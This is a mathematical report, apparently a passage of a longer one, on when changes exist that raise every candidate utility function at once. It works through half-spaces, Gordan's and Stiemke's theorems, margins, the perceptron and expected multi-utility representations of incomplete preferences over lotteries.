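# Directions that improve every candidate utility function at once: when they exist, how many there are, and where they vanish

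## What it means for a change to improve every candidate utility

A common improving direction is a way of changing things that raises several utility functions at once. A utility function assigns a number to each possible state of affairs, with higher numbers for better states. In standard decision theory, an agent has one such function and should maximize it. This rule no longer works when several functions, called candidate utilities, each have a claim to be the right one, because the best state under one may be close to the worst under another. A cautious alternative is to make a change only if it raises every candidate. For small changes, whether such a change exists depends on the angles between the directions in which the candidates rise fastest.

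### Where several utilities come from

One source is values that do not settle every comparison. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, takes the choice between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. Someone may prefer neither. That could mean that the two are equally good, and there is a test for it: make Lisbon slightly cheaper still. If the options had been equal, the improved Lisbon would now win. If the person still has no preference, the options were never equal, and philosophers call them incommensurable. (Usage varies. Some authors, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes, keep the word for things that people can rank but not measure on a common numerical scale.)

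*Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz, 2022) models such cases with a class of permissible preference orderings. A person may permissibly give a little more weight to price or a little more to architecture, and the two weightings rank different cities first. Each weighting yields a utility function, so the person has a set of them. Wang turns this into a decision procedure for a machine, which uses several reward models with slightly different weights and counts one option as better only when every model ranks it higher. A small discount on Lisbon raises its total in every model, but the models still rank the cities differently, so Lisbon does not count as better.

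A set of candidate utilities can also come from ignorance. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a software assistant that must learn a person's utility from her choices. A finite record of choices is compatible with many functions, any of which might be hers. Wang argues that incompleteness differs from ignorance, since experts could be certain, and unanimous, that no single set of weights is correct. The distinction affects whether further evidence could narrow the set, but not the geometry, which depends only on the functions in it. The functions may also belong to different people, as in the original case in economics.

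A set of utilities does not capture everything that people mean by values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility representations neglect incommensurability and that preferences miss the "thick semantic content" of values. Using many utilities instead of one answers the first objection but not the second.

Allowing only changes that improve every candidate utility is a demanding rule, because a loss on any one of them rules a change out. In one example from Benavoli and colleagues, a person has two utilities over numbered options. Option 2.8 scores 7.25 on the first utility and 1.79 on the second, while option 6.8 scores 9.47 and 3.05, so the rule allows a move from 2.8 to 6.8. Option 5.2 scores 9.1 and 8.88. Moving from 6.8 to 5.2 would add 5.83 to the second utility but take 0.37 from the first, so the rule forbids it. We can't say that the gain outweighs the loss,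 because comparing 5.83 with 0.37 is meaningful only if the two utilities share a unit, and the person's choices do not reveal one.

Another objection is that objectives should not always have equal vetoes. In *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal*, Varam and AlHajri (2026) train neural networks with accuracy as the main goal and small size as a side condition, and they object to methods that stop as soon as the two pull in opposite directions. Their objection is reasonable when one objective really does come first. The veto rule is for cases in which nobody can say which candidate utility should take priority.

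### Gradients and half-spaces

Suppose a town can adjust its library's weekly opening hours and its yearly book budget, measured in thousands of pounds. These are the controls, and the number of controls, n, is the dimension of the problem, so here n = 2. There are two candidate utilities. The first, u_1, rises by 3 for each extra hour and by 1 for each extra thousand pounds. The second, u_2, falls by 1 for each extra hour, because longer hours leave the staff less rest, and rises by 2 for each extra thousand pounds.

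The gradient of a utility, g_i, is the list of these rates: here g_1 = (3, 1) and g_2 = (−1, 2). Drawn as an arrow, it points in the direction in which the utility rises fastest. A direction v is a list of proportions in which to move the controls, so that (1, 1) stands for an hour and a thousand pounds together. The rate at which u_i changes as the town moves along v is the directional derivative, and for a smooth function it equals the dot product of gradient and direction, the sum of the products control by control:

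g_i·v = g_i1 v_1 + g_i2 v_2 + … + g_in v_n.

For v = (1, 1), the two rates are 3 + 1 = 4 and −1 + 2 = 1, so both utilities rise. For v = (1, 0), which only lengthens hours, the rates are 3 and −1, so the second utility falls and the change does not improve both.

The dot product also equals the length of g_i times the length of v times the cosine of the angle between them. When both lengths are positive, the sign depends only on the angle, so u_i rises along v exactly when v is less than 90° from g_i. The directions that meet this condition form an open half-space, which is everything on one side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to g_i (a line if there are two controls, a hyperplane if there are more than three). "Open" means that the plane itself is excluded. If the gradient is zero, for instance because the utility is already at its peak, no direction passes this test.

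A common improving direction must lie in all the half-spaces. Varam and AlHajri define it as a direction with a positive dot product with every gradient. Peitz and Dellnitz (2016), in *Gradient-Based Multiobjective Optimization with Uncertainties*, describe the set of such directions as an intersection of half-spaces, though they include the boundary. The common improving directions form a cone, called the improvement cone here, which contains every positive multiple of each member and the sum of any two members. Adding a candidate utility adds a half-space to the intersection, which can shrink the cone but never enlarge it.

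For the library, the cone consists of all the changes that raise both candidate utilities. Longer hours qualify if the budget rises by more than £500 for each extra hour, shorter hours qualify if it rises by more than £3,000 for each hour lost, and unchanged hours qualify if it rises at all.

### Why the test needs no common scale

Multiplying u_2 by 1,000 changes its gradient to (−1000, 2000) and its rate along (1, 1) from 1 to 1,000, which is still positive. In general (c g_i)·v = c (g_i·v), so a positive factor c never changes the sign, and the half-space of improving directions stays the same. The same holds for any smooth transformation with a positive slope, since by the chain rule the new gradient is the old one times that slope. This is useful because choices reveal a utility only up to an increasing transformation, as Benavoli and colleagues point out.

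By contrast, the direction that raises the sum of the utilities fastest depends on how each utility is scaled. The sum u_1 + u_2 has gradient (2, 3), so the quickest way to raise it includes longer hours. After the rescaling, the gradient of the sum is (−997, 2001), so the quickest way to raise it includes shorter hours, and moving in that direction lowers u_1.

*Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto* (Mornati, 2013) describes how Vilfredo Pareto met this problem in 1894 while trying to prove that free competition maximises ophelimity, his term for the satisfaction people get from goods. His first proof added up different people's ophelimities, and his colleagues Pantaleoni and Barone objected that such quantities cannot be added. Pareto's revised argument considers a small change in one production coefficient (the amount of some input that goes into a unit of output). It writes each person's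 gain as the product of two factors, the gain measured as a quantity of a single reference good and the satisfaction that person would get from a further unit of that good. The second factor cannot be compared between people, but it is positive for everyone, so the sign of the first factor determines whether a person gains or loses. Checking these signs is the half-space test with a single control. If all the signs are positive, the change is a gain for society; if some are negative, some people gain and others lose.

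The sign of a change in utility doesn't depend on the utility's units, but the size does. Varam and AlHajri require each side objective to make at least a set fraction of its best possible progress, and they have to normalise the gradients before they can apply the same fraction to every objective.

### All or some, small steps or large

Take v = (2, 1) in the library case. The first utility rises at rate 7 and the second at rate −2 + 2 = 0. The direction lies on the boundary of the improvement cone, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on the rule. "Raise every utility" excludes it, while "raise some and lower none" seems to allow it. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, call directions of this wider kind non-conflicting. But if u_2 curves downwards along v, any step lowers it, however short, even though its initial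 rate is zero. The strict rule avoids this problem, and it gives up little when the improvement cone is not empty: tilting v to (2, 1.1) makes the rates 7.1 and 0.2. A still weaker rule is to raise a chosen subset of the utilities and place no condition on the rest. *Effective Front-Descent Algorithms with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) observes that such partial directions can exist at points where no common one does.

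Even a strictly positive rate guarantees a gain only for a small enough step. Suppose there is one control x, now at 0, with u_1 = −(x − 1)² and u_2 = −(x − 0.1)². Both rise at first as x increases, but u_2 is back at its starting value by x = 0.2, and a step of 0.3 lowers it while u_1 is still rising. If each gradient changes no faster than some rate L per unit of distance, an assumption that Hu and colleagues describe as widely adopted, then a step of length t along a unit vector v changes u_i by at least t(g_i·v) − Lt²/2. This is positive for every positive t below 2(g_i·v)/L. For u_2 this limit is 0.2, which is exact. With many candidates, any step shorter than the smallest of their limits is guaranteed to improve every utility.

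The local test can also miss improvements. If the utilities have peaks separated by a valley, every small step from a point may lower at least one utility even though a large step would raise them all. The definitions of optimality therefore consider all available points, not just nearby ones. A point is Pareto-optimal if no available point is at least as high on every utility and higher on at least one. It is weakly Pareto-optimal if no available point is higher on every utility. For example, if the only two options have utilities (5, 2) and (5, 3), the first is weakly Pareto-optimal because the second is not higher on both utilities. It is not Pareto-optimal, because the second is equal on one utility and higher on the other. A drawback of moving only when every utility rises is that someone who starts at the first option will never move to the second.

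A point with no common improving direction is called Pareto-stationary. When the controls can move in every direction, every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary. Hu and colleagues recall that the converse doesn't hold in general, but that a Pareto-stationary point is at least weakly Pareto-optimal if all the utilities are concave (dome-shaped, with no valleys).

### Two utilities at an angle

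With two utilities the size of the improvement cone follows from a single number, the angle φ between the gradients. In a plane, each utility accepts an arc of 180° centred on its gradient. The centres are φ apart, so the arcs overlap in 180° − φ, and the share of all directions that both accept is

(180° − φ) / 360°.

The share of directions that improve both utilities is 1/3 when their gradients are 60° apart, 1/4 at 90°, 1/6 at 120° and zero at 180°. Even when the gradients point the same way, the share is only 1/2, because half of all directions reduce each utility.

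The formula holds in any dimension of two or more. The two gradients span a plane, and the part of v perpendicular to that plane adds nothing to either dot product. If every direction in the full space is equally likely, then by symmetry the part of v in the plane is equally likely to point in any direction within it, so the calculation is the same as before. In three dimensions, the acceptable directions form a wedge shaped like a segment of an orange.

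So two utilities with non-zero gradients have a common improving direction unless their gradients are exactly opposed. Otherwise, the direction midway between the gradients is φ/2 from each, which is less than 90°. When φ is 179°, a randomly chosen direction improves both utilities with probability 1/360. Peitz and Dellnitz note that the region of acceptable directions narrows in this way as a point approaches the Pareto-optimal set.

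The share of directions that improve both utilities depends on the units used for the controls, although whether such a direction exists does not. With the library's budget measured in thousands of pounds, the gradients are about 98° apart and the share is 23%. With the budget in hundreds of pounds, the gradients become (3, 0.1) and (−1, 0.2), which are about 167° apart, and the share is just under 4%. The same packages improve both utilities in either case, but choosing a direction at random means something different in each. Any statement about how rare common improvements are therefore depends on the choice of units.

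The eight cases in this report examine when a set of utilities has a common improving direction, how large the set of such directions is, and where it vanishes. With three utilities and two controls, there may be no common improving direction even if no two gradients are exactly opposed, and Gordan's alternative gives the exact test. The second case covers incomplete preferences over lotteries, which are represented by a set of utilities. The third uses two utilities with different ideal points to show how the cone of improving directions closes as the point nears an optimum. The fourth draws gradients at random to show how extra dimensions affect the chance that a common improving direction exists, and the fifth considers the chance that a random change improves many utilities at once. The last three cases come from practice. They are the US income tax before 1975, neural networks and language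 models with several training objectives, and reinforcement learning in which the designer knows the reward only to within an angle.

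## Three utilities and two controls: Gordan's alternative

With two controls, three utilities can have no common improving direction without any coincidence in their gradients, whereas two utilities have none only if their gradients happen to be exactly opposed.

Take the library again, but suppose that u_1 now rises by only 2 for each extra hour, so that g_1 = (2, 1). The gradient of u_2 is still (−1, 2). A third candidate, u_3, gives weight to what the library costs taxpayers. It falls by 1 for each extra hour and by 3 for each extra thousand pounds, so g_3 = (−1, −3). These three gradients add up to zero:

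(2, 1) + (−1, 2) + (−1, −3) = (0, 0).

The three rates of change therefore also add up to zero in every direction. For v = (1, 3) they are 5, 5 and −10, and for v = (1, 0) they are 2, −1 and −1. Three positive numbers can't add up to zero, so no direction raises all three utilities.

### The theorem and its proof

Cancellation of this kind is the only thing that can prevent a common improvement. The result goes back to 1873 and to Gordan, in *Ueber die Auflösung linearer Gleichungen mit reellen Coefficienten* ("On the solution of linear equations with real coefficients"). The title mentions only equations, and a reviewer of *Different motivations and goals in the historical development of the theory of systems of linear inequalities* calls Gordan's result a "disguised" theorem about inequalities. Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, gives the modern form. For any gradients g_1,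 …, g_m, exactly one of these statements is true:

(a) Some direction v has g_i·v > 0 for every i.

(b) Some non-negative multipliers λ_1, …, λ_m that sum to one make the gradients cancel: λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_m g_m = 0.

We can require the multipliers to sum to one without loss of generality, since we can divide any non-negative weights by their total unless they are all zero. In the library case each multiplier is 1/3, but multipliers need not be equal. If u_1 still rose by 3 for each extra hour, the gradients would cancel under the multipliers 0.25, 0.4 and 0.35, and a common improvement would still be impossible.

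Geometrically, (b) means that the origin belongs to the gradient hull, the set of all weighted averages of the gradients. For two gradients the hull is a line segment, which passes through the origin only by coincidence. For three gradients in a plane it is usually a triangle. Here the origin is well inside the triangle, so small changes to the gradients leave it there. Border also points out that in the degenerate case where one gradient is zero, (b) holds with all the weight on that gradient.

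To see that (a) and (b) can't both be true, suppose they are and take the dot product of v with the cancelling sum:

λ_1 (g_1·v) + … + λ_m (g_m·v) = 0.

No term on the left is negative, and at least one is positive, because the multipliers sum to one and every rate is positive. So the left side is greater than zero, which is a contradiction.

It is harder to show that one of the two statements must be true. Suppose that (b) is false, so that the origin lies outside the hull. The hull is closed and bounded, so it has a point p nearest to the origin, and p is not zero. Pick any gradient g_i and move a fraction t of the way from p towards it. The hull contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the new point is still in the hull and can't be nearer to the origin than p:

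|p + t(g_i − p)|² ≥ |p|².

Multiplying out and subtracting |p|² from both sides leaves 2t p·(g_i − p) + t²|g_i − p|² ≥ 0. Now divide by t and let t shrink to zero. What remains is p·(g_i − p) ≥ 0, or

g_i·p ≥ |p|² > 0.

The same argument works for every gradient, so v = p is a common improving direction. Border's notes suggest a different proof, from a related result by Julius Farkas, but the nearest-point argument also produces a direction.

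Suppose a charity pays for the books, so that u_3 no longer depends on the book budget and g_3 = (−1, 0). For multipliers to make (2, 1), (−1, 2) and (−1, 0) cancel, the second coordinates must satisfy λ_1 + 2λ_2 = 0, which forces λ_1 and λ_2 to be zero. All the weight is then on g_3, which is not zero, so (b) is false and, by Gordan's theorem, a common improving direction exists. One is v = (−1, 3), an hour less and £3,000 more, which raises the three utilities at rates 1, 7 and 1. A cut in hours improves all three if the book budget rises by more than £2,000 for each hour cut.

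The nearest point of the new hull is p = (−0.1, 0.3), which equals 0.3 g_1 + 0.7 g_3, and v = (−1, 3) is ten times p. The gradient g_2 has no weight in p because it lies between g_1 and g_3, so any direction that raises both u_1 and u_3 also raises u_2.

Either answer to Gordan's question is easy to check. If a common improvement v exists, anyone can compute its m dot products with the gradients, and if none exists, anyone can add up the gradients weighted by the multipliers. The points where multipliers exist are called Pareto-stationary. *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization* (Fliege, Vaz and Vicente, 2018) calls them Pareto critical. The paper minimises functions instead of maximising them, but reversing the sign of every gradient doesn't affect whether the weighted gradients cancel.

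### Why checking pairs is not enough

In the blocked case, with g_3 = (−1, −3), every pair of utilities still has directions that improve both. The direction (1, 3) raises u_1 and u_2, (3, −2) raises u_1 and u_3, and (−1, 0) raises u_2 and u_3. Someone who checked only pairs might wrongly conclude that some direction improves all three.

Half of all directions raise two of the three utilities and lower the third. The gradients g_1 and g_2 are 90° apart, and g_3 is 135° from each of them. By the formula for two utilities, a quarter of all directions therefore improve both u_1 and u_2, and an eighth improve each of the other two pairs.

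With two controls, it is enough to check groups of three utilities, and with n controls, groups of n + 1. This is because gradients that cancel at all can cancel with at most n + 1 positive multipliers, by Carathéodory's theorem. If more than n + 1 multipliers are positive, we can find numbers μ_i for those gradients, not all zero, such that both the μ_i and the μ_i g_i sum to zero, because these conditions are only n + 1 linear equations in more than n + 1 unknowns. We then subtract a growing multiple of the μ_i from the multipliers until one of them reaches zero. The gradients still cancel and the multipliers still sum to one, but fewer of them are positive. We can repeat this until at most n + 1 positive multipliers remain.

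So if a hundred candidate utilities over two controls have no common improving direction, some group of at most three of them has none either. The number of controls matters because, with a third control, three gradients would usually not lie in one plane through the origin, and they could cancel only by coincidence.

### Changes that lower no utility

Gordan's theorem is about changes that raise every utility. Stiemke (1915), in *Über positive Lösungen homogener linearer Gleichungen* ("On positive solutions of homogeneous linear equations"), gave the matching test for the weaker requirement that a change raise at least one utility and lower none. Either some v has g_i·v ≥ 0 for every i and g_i·v > 0 for at least one, or the gradients sum to zero under some set of strictly positive weights, but not both.

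The difference appears when some multiplier has to be zero. Let g_1 = (1, 0), g_2 = (−1, 0) and g_3 = (0, 1), so that the first candidate rises with opening hours, the second falls with them, and the third depends only on the book budget. The multipliers 1/2, 1/2 and 0 make the gradients cancel, so no change raises all three candidates. But increasing the book budget, v = (0, 1), changes them at rates 0, 0 and 1. This is consistent with Stiemke's theorem because the gradients cancel only when g_3 has zero weight. In the blocked library case, equal weights make the gradients cancel, so even the permissive rule allows no improvement.

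A dot product again shows that the two alternatives exclude each other. If every multiplier is positive, one positive rate makes the weighted sum positive unless another rate is negative. For the converse, Border looks at rates instead of directions. Each v produces a list of m rates, and the lists from all directions form a linear subspace M. Let Δ be the set of lists with non-negative entries that sum to one. If no v satisfies the permissive rule, M and Δ have no point in common, because any v whose rates lie in Δ would satisfy it.

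A hyperplane then strictly separates the two sets, so some list q has a larger dot product with every member of Δ than with any member of M. Since M contains all multiples of its members, q must have a zero dot product with each of them; otherwise scaling would make the product arbitrarily large. Hence q has a positive dot product with every member of Δ. These members include the lists with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so every entry of q is positive. Since q has a zero dot product with the rates from every direction, the gradients weighted by the q_i sum to zero.

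Both theorems are special cases of a result from Theodore Motzkin's thesis, as the entry *Motzkin transposition theorem* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics explains. Motzkin's version allows three kinds of requirement at once: some quantities must rise, others must not fall, and others must stay fixed. The multipliers on quantities that must stay fixed can have either sign. For example, suppose that the council freezes the book budget in the case where g_3 = (−1, 0). The budget has gradient (0, 1), and

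1/3 (2, 1) + 2/3 (−1, 0) − 1/3 (0, 1) = (0, 0),

so a common improvement no longer exists. There is also a version for controls that can only increase, which Border's notes trace to Jean Ville. In that setting a common improvement is impossible exactly when some weighted average of the gradients has no positive entry. If the library could only add hours and money, g_3 = (−1, 0) would meet this condition by itself.

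### The margin

Gordan's test has a yes-or-no answer, but a common improving direction may exist only barely, with some utility rising so slowly that a small error in its gradient would reverse the sign. Ramdas and Peña (2018), in *Towards A Deeper Geometric, Analytic and Algorithmic Understanding of Margins*, study a number that measures this. The margin ρ is the largest rate of improvement that a direction of unit length can guarantee to every utility:

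ρ = max over |v| = 1 of the smallest g_i·v.

A positive margin means that a common improving direction exists, and the margin then equals the distance from the origin to the gradient hull. Ramdas and Peña's proof has four steps.

1. Replace the smallest rate by the smallest weighted average of the rates. This changes nothing, since an average can't be lower than its lowest member. So ρ is the maximum over v of the minimum over λ of v·(λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_m g_m).
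2. Let v have any length up to one. This also changes nothing when ρ is positive, because shortening v only reduces a positive guarantee.
3. Swap the order, so that the minimum over λ comes first and the maximum over v is inside it. The minimax theorem permits this because the expression is linear in v and in λ and each ranges over a closed, bounded and convex set. (Step 2 was necessary because the set of vectors of length exactly one is not convex.)
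4. For given multipliers, the best v points along λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_m g_m, and the dot product is then the length of that vector. What remains is the length of the shortest vector in the hull, which is the distance from the origin.

For the gradients (2, 1), (−1, 2) and (−1, 0), the point of the convex hull nearest the origin is (−0.1, 0.3), so the margin is its distance from the origin, 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. The unit vector along v = (−1, 3) attains this margin, improving the three utilities at rates of 0.32, 2.21 and 0.32. The direction (−1, 4) also improves all three, but its smallest rate is only 0.24 per unit of length.

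Ramdas and Peña use the margin to extend Gordan's theorem. For any number γ ≥ 0, either some unit direction raises every utility faster than γ, or some weighted average of the gradients has length γ or less. Gordan's theorem is the case γ = 0. This helps when a computer finds multipliers that almost cancel the gradients. If the weighted average has length 0.01, a common improving direction may still exist, but no unit direction can raise every utility faster than 0.01.

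When the origin is inside the hull, the margin is negative, and its size is the radius of the largest ball around the origin that fits in the hull. In the blocked case that radius is 1, so every unit direction lowers at least one utility at a rate of 1 or more. Lengthening hours alone, v = (1, 0), keeps the worst decline to 1, with rates 2, −1 and −1. Ramdas and Peña discuss a weakness of this measure. If some direction is perpendicular to all the gradients, moving along it changes no utility, so the margin can't be negative however strongly the utilities conflict. They therefore consider only directions that are combinations of the gradients.

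The value of the margin depends on the units of the utilities, but its sign does not. If we measure u_2 in units a hundred times larger, its gradient shrinks from (−1, 2) to (−0.01, 0.02), and the margin drops from 0.32 to below 0.023. To avoid this, we can divide each gradient by its length before computing the margin. Cheung, Cucker and Hauser work with the reciprocal of this normalised margin in *On Tail Decay and Moment Estimates of a Condition Number for Random Linear Conic Systems*. The reciprocal depends only on the angles between the gradients, so it does not change when a utility is rescaled. It still depends on the units of the controls, because the angles do.

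For two unit gradients at an angle φ, the hull is the segment between their tips. Its nearest point is the midpoint, which lies at distance

ρ = cos(φ/2)

from the origin. The margin is 0.87 when the gradients are 60° apart, 0.5 at 120° and 0.09 at 170°. With more gradients, φ/2 gives way to the angular radius of the smallest circular cap on the unit sphere that contains all of them, a description that appears in *A coordinate-free condition number for convex programming* (2011). In the case with g_3 = (−1, 0), g_1 and g_3 are about 153° apart with g_2 between them, so the normalised margin is cos(76.7°), or 0.23.

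### How much error a common direction survives

In practice someone has to estimate the gradients, and the estimates may be wrong. For unit gradients, the margin is also the size of the smallest error that could destroy every common improving direction, a result that Ramdas and Peña credit to Cheung and Cucker (2001), in *A new condition number for linear programming*. (The sentence that introduces the formula in Ramdas and Peña's paper speaks of the "largest perturbation", but the formula itself takes a minimum.)

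Let v be the unit direction that attains the margin, and suppose that each gradient is off by an error vector shorter than ρ. An error can change a rate along v by no more than its own length, so every rate stays positive and v still works. But errors of length exactly ρ can be enough to leave no direction that improves every utility. Subtracting the nearest point p from every gradient makes the weighted average that equaled p zero, so multipliers exist. In the example, subtracting (−0.1, 0.3) turns g_1 and g_3 into (2.1, 0.7) and (−0.9, −0.3), which sum to zero when weighted by 0.3 and 0.7.

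None of this requires unit gradients, but normalising them makes the errors easier to interpret, because an error of 0.1 then means a tenth of the gradient's length for every utility.

We can also express the tolerance as an angle, as *Robust Smoothed Analysis of a Condition Number for Linear Programming* (Bürgisser and Amelunxen, 2008) does. If the best v is within 77° of every gradient, each gradient can turn by up to 13° in any direction and still be less than 90° from v. The margin of unit gradients is the sine of the angle by which they can all turn before a common improving direction may be lost. For two gradients separated by an angle φ, that angle is 90° − φ/2, which is 60° when φ is 60°, 30° when φ is 120°, and 5° when φ is 170°. At 170° a common improving direction exists if the gradients are exact, but anyone whose estimates could be off by 6° can't rely on it.

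The normalised margin is also the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the improvement cone when centred at the best unit direction, which is why *Some preconditioners for systems of linear inequalities* (2013) uses the term thickness. A thick cone tolerates errors in v as well as in the gradients, which matters if the library can't implement a package exactly.

### Separating labelled points

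Finding a common improving direction is the same problem as linear classification in machine learning. Each data point x_i has a label y_i, either +1 or −1, and the aim is to find a hyperplane through the origin that separates the positive points from the negative ones. If w is perpendicular to the hyperplane and points toward the positive side, the condition is y_i(w·x_i) > 0 for every i. If g_i = y_i x_i, this becomes g_i·w > 0, which is statement (a) of Gordan's theorem. For instance, g_3 = (−1, 0) corresponds to the point (1, 0) with a negative label, and the line perpendicular to (−1, 3) separates that point from the positive points (2, 1) and (−1, 2).

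Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron algorithm solves the problem by starting with w = 0 and repeatedly adding to w a gradient with g_i·w ≤ 0, until every dot product is positive. If it adds g_1 first and then always adds the gradient with the lowest dot product, then for (2, 1), (−1, 2) and (−1, 0), w moves through (2, 1), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (1, 2), (0, 2), (−1, 2), (1, 3) and (0, 3), and stops at (−1, 3). It has added g_1 three times and g_3 seven times, in the same proportions as their weights in the nearest point. The final w is exactly the best direction only by luck, since the original perceptron stops at the first direction that works. Ramdas and Peña prove that a normalised variant, which keeps w equal to a weighted average of the gradients, approaches the best direction if it continues to run.

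The number of corrections is at most R²/ρ², where R is the length of the longest gradient. The proof, from 1962, bounds the length of w from below and above. Let v be the unit direction that attains the margin. Each correction raises w·v by at least ρ, so after k corrections w has length at least kρ. But each correction adds a gradient whose dot product with w is zero or negative, so it raises the squared length of w by at most R². Therefore k²ρ² ≤ kR², so k ≤ R²/ρ².

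In the example the bound is 5/0.1 = 50 corrections, and the algorithm made ten. Scaling the gradients to unit length lowers the bound to 1/ρ², or about 19. Ramdas and Peña (2015), in *Margins, Kernels and Non-linear Smoothed Perceptrons*, show that normalising never makes the bound worse and can make it much better. In their example the data lie along two lines through the origin, at distances between 1/r and r. The bound is 50 corrections with normalisation and r⁴ times as large without it, or 500,000 when r = 10.

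Near-opposed gradients are expensive even after normalisation. For two unit gradients the bound is 4 corrections at 120° and about 132 at 170°.

If no common improving direction exists, the original perceptron never stops. In the blocked case it adds g_1 to reach (2, 1), then g_3 to reach (1, −2), then g_2 to return to (0, 0), and repeats this loop forever. The loop contains each gradient exactly once, so counting the additions gives the equal multipliers that prove the case is blocked. The counts are also informative in general. Ramdas and Peña report that when unit gradients can cancel, the normalised variant takes at most 1/ε² steps to find multipliers that give a weighted average of the gradients with length at most ε, for any chosen ε.

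## Incomplete preferences over lotteries: a set of utilities and its dual cone

The half-space test is usually reliable only for small steps, but when the options are lotteries it is exact for changes of any size. A lottery is a list of probabilities, one for each possible outcome, and expected utility theory values it at the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. For a lottery p over three outcomes A, B and C, this is

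E_p[u] = p(A) u(A) + p(B) u(B) + p(C) u(C).

The probabilities are the controls, and expected utility is linear in them, so its gradient at every lottery is the list of utilities, (u(A), u(B), u(C)). Exchanging p for a lottery q changes expected utility by u·(q − p), so whether the exchange is an improvement depends only on the difference q − p. The starting lottery still limits which exchanges are available, because no probability can fall below zero. The entries of q − p sum to zero, so adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome changes no comparison.

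### An exchange that two utilities dispute

Suppose a person is sure that A is the best outcome and C the worst, but not how good B is. One candidate utility is u_1 = (1, 0.8, 0), which puts B close to A, and the other is u_2 = (1, 0.2, 0), which puts it close to C. She has B and can exchange it for a gamble that gives A with probability x and C otherwise. The change is (x, −1, 1 − x), and its effects on the two expected utilities are

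x − 0.8 and x − 0.2.

The exchange raises both utilities if x is above 0.8 and lowers both if x is below 0.2, in which case she should keep B. Between 0.2 and 0.8, the exchange raises u_2 but lowers u_1, so neither option is better under both candidates. At exactly 0.8, u_1 stays the same, so the strict rule forbids the exchange.

Adding a third candidate, u_3 = (1, 0.5, 0), does not change the disputed range. The exchange changes u_3 by x − 0.5, which is positive whenever x is above 0.8 and negative whenever x is below 0.2. Adding u_3 creates no new disagreement about other exchanges either, because u_3 is the average of u_1 and u_2, so it rises when both rise and falls when both fall.

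### Preferences as a cone of accepted changes

So far we have started with a set of utilities and derived the accepted exchanges from it. The expected multi-utility theorem starts instead with a person's preferences over lotteries, which may leave some pairs unranked, and shows when a set of utilities represents those preferences.

Aumann (1962) began this line of work in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. Completeness is the axiom that a person can compare any two lotteries, and Aumann wrote that "we find it hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) explain in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that he looked for a single utility that rises whenever the person strictly prefers the new lottery. But a single utility ranks every pair of lotteries, so it can't show which pairs she leaves unranked.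 In the example, u_3 rises with every exchange she prefers, but it also ranks the gamble above B at x = 0.6, where she has no preference. Aumann (1964) reported that one of the 1962 theorems was false as stated, though true when finitely many linear functions define the preferences.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, used a set of utilities instead. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, restates their axioms for a finite number of outcomes. "Weakly prefers" here means "finds at least as good":

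- Preorder: she weakly prefers every lottery to itself, and if she weakly prefers r to q and q to p, she weakly prefers r to p.
- Independence: she weakly prefers q to p exactly when she still does after someone mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.
- Continuity: if she weakly prefers one mixture to another for a series of mixing proportions, she also does at the limit of the series.

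A person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a set U of utilities such that she weakly prefers q to p if and only if E_q[u] ≥ E_p[u] for every u in U. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) interprets the members of U as utilities she regards as plausible candidates for her own preferences.

The proof turns the preferences into a cone. Let C contain every difference q − p for which she weakly prefers q to p, along with all non-negative multiples of these differences. We first show that her preference depends only on the difference. Suppose she weakly prefers q to p, and another pair of lotteries has the same difference, s − r = q − p. By independence, she weakly prefers ½q + ½r to ½p + ½r. Since q + r = p + s, the first mixture equals ½s + ½p. Both mixtures give p weight ½, so independence lets us remove it, and she weakly prefers s to r.

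Mixing two lotteries with a third shrinks the difference between them without changing its direction, so the length of a change doesn't affect whether she accepts it. Transitivity means that two accepted changes add up to an accepted change, so C is convex. Continuity means that C includes its boundary. If preferences were also complete, C would contain each change, its opposite, or both. It would then be a half-space (or the whole space, if she were indifferent to everything), and a single utility would be enough. Without completeness, C can be narrower than a half-space.

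Finally, a closed convex cone is the intersection of all the half-spaces that contain it. For any change outside C, the nearest-point argument behind Gordan's theorem gives a plane that separates the change from C. The vector perpendicular to that plane has one number for each outcome, so we can read it as a utility. Together these utilities form U.

Independence is plausible because the controls are probabilities. McCarthy and colleagues point out that few people's preferences satisfy it when the controls are proportions of coffee, milk and sugar. Transitivity makes the cone convex. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, study preferences without transitivity. In Leonetti's version for lotteries, a person has several sets of utilities and accepts a change if at least one utility in each set does not fall. The changes she accepts still form a cone, but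 two of them may add up to a change she doesn't accept.

### The dual cone and the bipolar theorem

The dual cone of a set of vectors contains every vector that has a non-negative dot product with all of them. For a set of utilities, the dual cone consists of the changes that lower none of them, which are the accepted changes. Taking the dual again gives every utility that no accepted change lowers. By the bipolar theorem, these utilities form the smallest closed convex cone that contains the original utilities and the constants. The constants are included because a utility that is equal for all outcomes never changes.

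The example with A, B and C is small enough to check by hand. A change lowers neither u_1 nor u_2 exactly when it is a non-negative combination of

(0.8, −1, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1, −0.8).

The first change replaces B with a gamble that gives A with probability 0.8 and C otherwise, the worst terms on which she would give up B. The second gives her B in exchange for a gamble that gives A with probability 0.2 and C otherwise. From these two changes alone, we can find every utility function under which neither change lowers expected utility. None of them ranks C above A, because the two changes add up to a move from C to A. Subtracting a constant and rescaling turns any utility that ranks A above C into the form (1, b, 0). The first change then requires 0.8 − b ≥ 0 and the second requires b − 0.2 ≥ 0, so b can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, which gives u_1, u_2 and everything between them.

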